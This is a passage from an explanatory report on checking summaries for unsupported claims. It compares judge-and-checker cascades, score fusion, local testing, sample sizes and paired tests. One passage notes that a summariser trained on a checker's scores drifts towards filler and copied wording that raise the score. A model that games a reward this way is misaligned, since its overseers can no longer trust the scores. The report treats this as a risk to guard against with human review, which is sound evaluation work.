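A user who cares more about one kind of error can send the judge only the claims the checker accepts, or only those it rejects. Although do Rosario and Atef did not test this, their counts of shared and separate errors are enough to calculate the results. The costs assume that the claims sent to Astra are of average length.

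| Rule | Claims sent to Astra | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | None | 23.2% | 18.2% | $0.05 |
| Astra rechecks Jev's rejections | 41.6% | 25.3% | 14.1% | $3.76 |
| Astra rechecks Jev's acceptances | 58.4% | 12.1% | 30.6% | $5.26 |
| Astra alone | All | 14.1% | 26.6% | $8.93 |

Rechecking accepted claims lets through slightly fewer unsupported claims than using Astra alone and costs 41% less. However, it raises more false alarms, because a claim now passes only if both models accept it.

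The saving would be smaller on ordinary summaries. In this sample, 40% of claims were unsupported. If only 10% were, Jev would accept about 76% of claims at the same error rates, and rechecking the accepted claims would cost $6.83 per thousand claims overall. Rechecking only the rejected claims would become cheaper, at about $2.20, and suits an editor who wants fewer false alarms.

### Combining scores

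Fusion runs several checkers on every claim and merges their scores, so it costs more than any one of them, while a cascade costs less than using its judge alone. Malin and colleagues merged scores with an Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns from human ratings how much each score should add to or subtract from the total. Because the total is a sum, a user can see how much each score contributed.

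For dialogue summaries, the model gave 43% of the weight to measures that turn texts into graphs of people, things and relations, and 26% to the LLM judge. This is odd because no graph measure had a correlation above 0.17 with human ratings, while the judge's was 0.58. The graph measures might capture something the judge misses, but a model trained on few ratings can also give weight to noise.

Fusion barely helped on summaries, so it isn't worth the extra cost there. It raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.80 on long answers to questions, and may be worth trying when a user has many labels.

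### A test on one's own summaries

Godbole and Jia urge users to check a metric by hand on each new kind of document and each new summariser. A test that compares one judge with one specialised checker can go as follows:

1. **Draw a sample.** Take recent summaries at random from the system in use, with their sources, and split them into sentences. Leave nothing out for being too easy or too messy.
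2. **Label the sentences.** Two people label each one separately, following a written rule, without seeing any model's verdict. They then discuss their differences and mark the sentences that remain unclear.
3. **Divide the summaries in half.** Keep all summaries of the same source in the same half, so that nothing learned from one half gives away the other.
4. **Settle the set-up on the first half.** Choose the judge's prompt, any worked examples and both thresholds. Record the exact version of each model.
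5. **Run both on the second half once.** Compare them with a paired test, and change nothing afterwards.

The cascade study shows why the halves have to be separate. When Do Rosario and Atef chose the threshold on the same claims they scored, balanced accuracy was 75.8% instead of 74.1%, and the apparent cost fell from $2.92 to $1.62. Even 495 claims were too few to settle the threshold. Over 1,000 repeated fits, the procedure mostly chose one of two values, one sending 17% of claims to Astra and the other 65%.

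Recording the version matters because results change between runs. An earlier run of Jev on the same 495 claims differed on seven verdicts and scored 0.8 points lower.

### How many sentences to label

Balanced accuracy averages two shares, so its standard error is

½ × √(TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁ + TNR(1 − TNR)/*n*₀),

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims. With 200 of each and both rates at 80%, this is ½ × √(0.16/200 + 0.16/200) = 0.02. The 95% range is about twice that, or 4 points either way.

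| Supported and unsupported claims in the second half | Balanced accuracy | Share of unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | ± 5.5 points | ± 7.8 points |
| 200 and 200 | ± 3.9 points | ± 5.5 points |
| 900 and 100 | ± 4.1 points | ± 7.8 points |
| 400 and 400 | ± 2.8 points | ± 3.9 points |

The number of sentences with the rarer label limits how precise the estimates can be. A random set of 1,000 sentences, 100 of them with errors, gives barely more precision than a set of 100 sentences with errors and 200 without. The true ranges are also somewhat wider than these, because sentences from the same summary tend to be right or wrong together.

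These numbers apply only to the second half, so 200 claims of each label there means 400 of each in total. The annotators in *MiniCheck* took about 1 minute 40 seconds per claim, with documents of under 200 words. At that rate, two people who each labelled all 800 claims would need 44 hours in total. Running GPT-5.2 on the same claims would cost about $10, so almost all of the test's cost is human time.

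If one sentence in ten is unsupported, finding 400 errors means labelling 4,000 randomly chosen sentences. Running both models first and labelling a larger share of the sentences that either one rejects reduces this work, though the annotators still shouldn't see the verdicts. The results then have to be weighted to correct for the uneven sampling. If the sample includes half of the rejected sentences but only a tenth of the others, each of the others has to count five times as much. Without this weighting, both models would look worse than they are, which is also the problem with FaithBench.

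### The paired test

McNemar's test counts the claims that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two models are equally accurate, each has a 50% chance of being the one that is right on any such claim.

Suppose the second half has 200 claims of each label, and the models give different verdicts on 60 of the 400. The judge is right on 38 of these and the checker on 22, which puts the judge 4 percentage points ahead in accuracy. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so the result is borderline. A user who needs to detect gaps smaller than 4 points has to label more claims.

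The test should also be run on each label separately, because similar overall accuracy can hide differences in the errors two systems make. In the cascade study, Jev alone was right on 41 claims and Astra alone on 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Among the unsupported claims, however, Jev alone wrongly accepted 22 and Astra alone only 4 (p = 0.0005).

If the second half has many more supported than unsupported claims, McNemar's test on all of them mostly reflects the supported ones. The user can instead draw the same number of whole summaries at random from the second half, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap in balanced accuracy. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the gap. Drawing whole summaries also accounts for errors that occur together in the same summary.

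### Matching the checker to the use

Uses differ widely in how many claims need checking and how much a missed error matters. Training a summariser on a checker's scores might take a million five-sentence summaries, which at the prices above would cost about $92 to score with MiniCheck and $64,000 with GPT-5.2. Training also pushes the summariser towards whatever raises the score, including filler and copied wording, so a different model or a person has to inspect the results regularly.

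High-stakes review is the opposite case, with few summaries and serious consequences for missed errors. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which promotes a system with several layers of checks, points out that a judge that catches 95% of unsupported answers still passes one in twenty, and that it may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer. The 66 errors that Jev and Astra share suggest that a second model helps less than its accuracy implies. A person therefore has to read the summaries that both models accept.

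| Use | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a large stream of summaries | A small checker or a cheap judge that has passed the local test, with its threshold set to match the error rate | The volume is high and the trend matters more than any single verdict. People should still label a fresh sample from time to time. |
| Ranking summarisers | A strong judge with worked examples, from a company that made none of the summarisers | A few thousand claims cost little, and small biases can reverse a close ranking. People should label a sample from each system. |
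| Reward for training a summariser | A specialised checker run on the user's own machines, using the lowest sentence score | Training needs millions of fast, cheap scores. The lowest score stops filler from hiding a bad sentence. |
| High-stakes review | A person reads every summary against its source, with a judge and a checker marking doubtful sentences | Both models can miss the same error, and a missed error costs far more than the reading time. |
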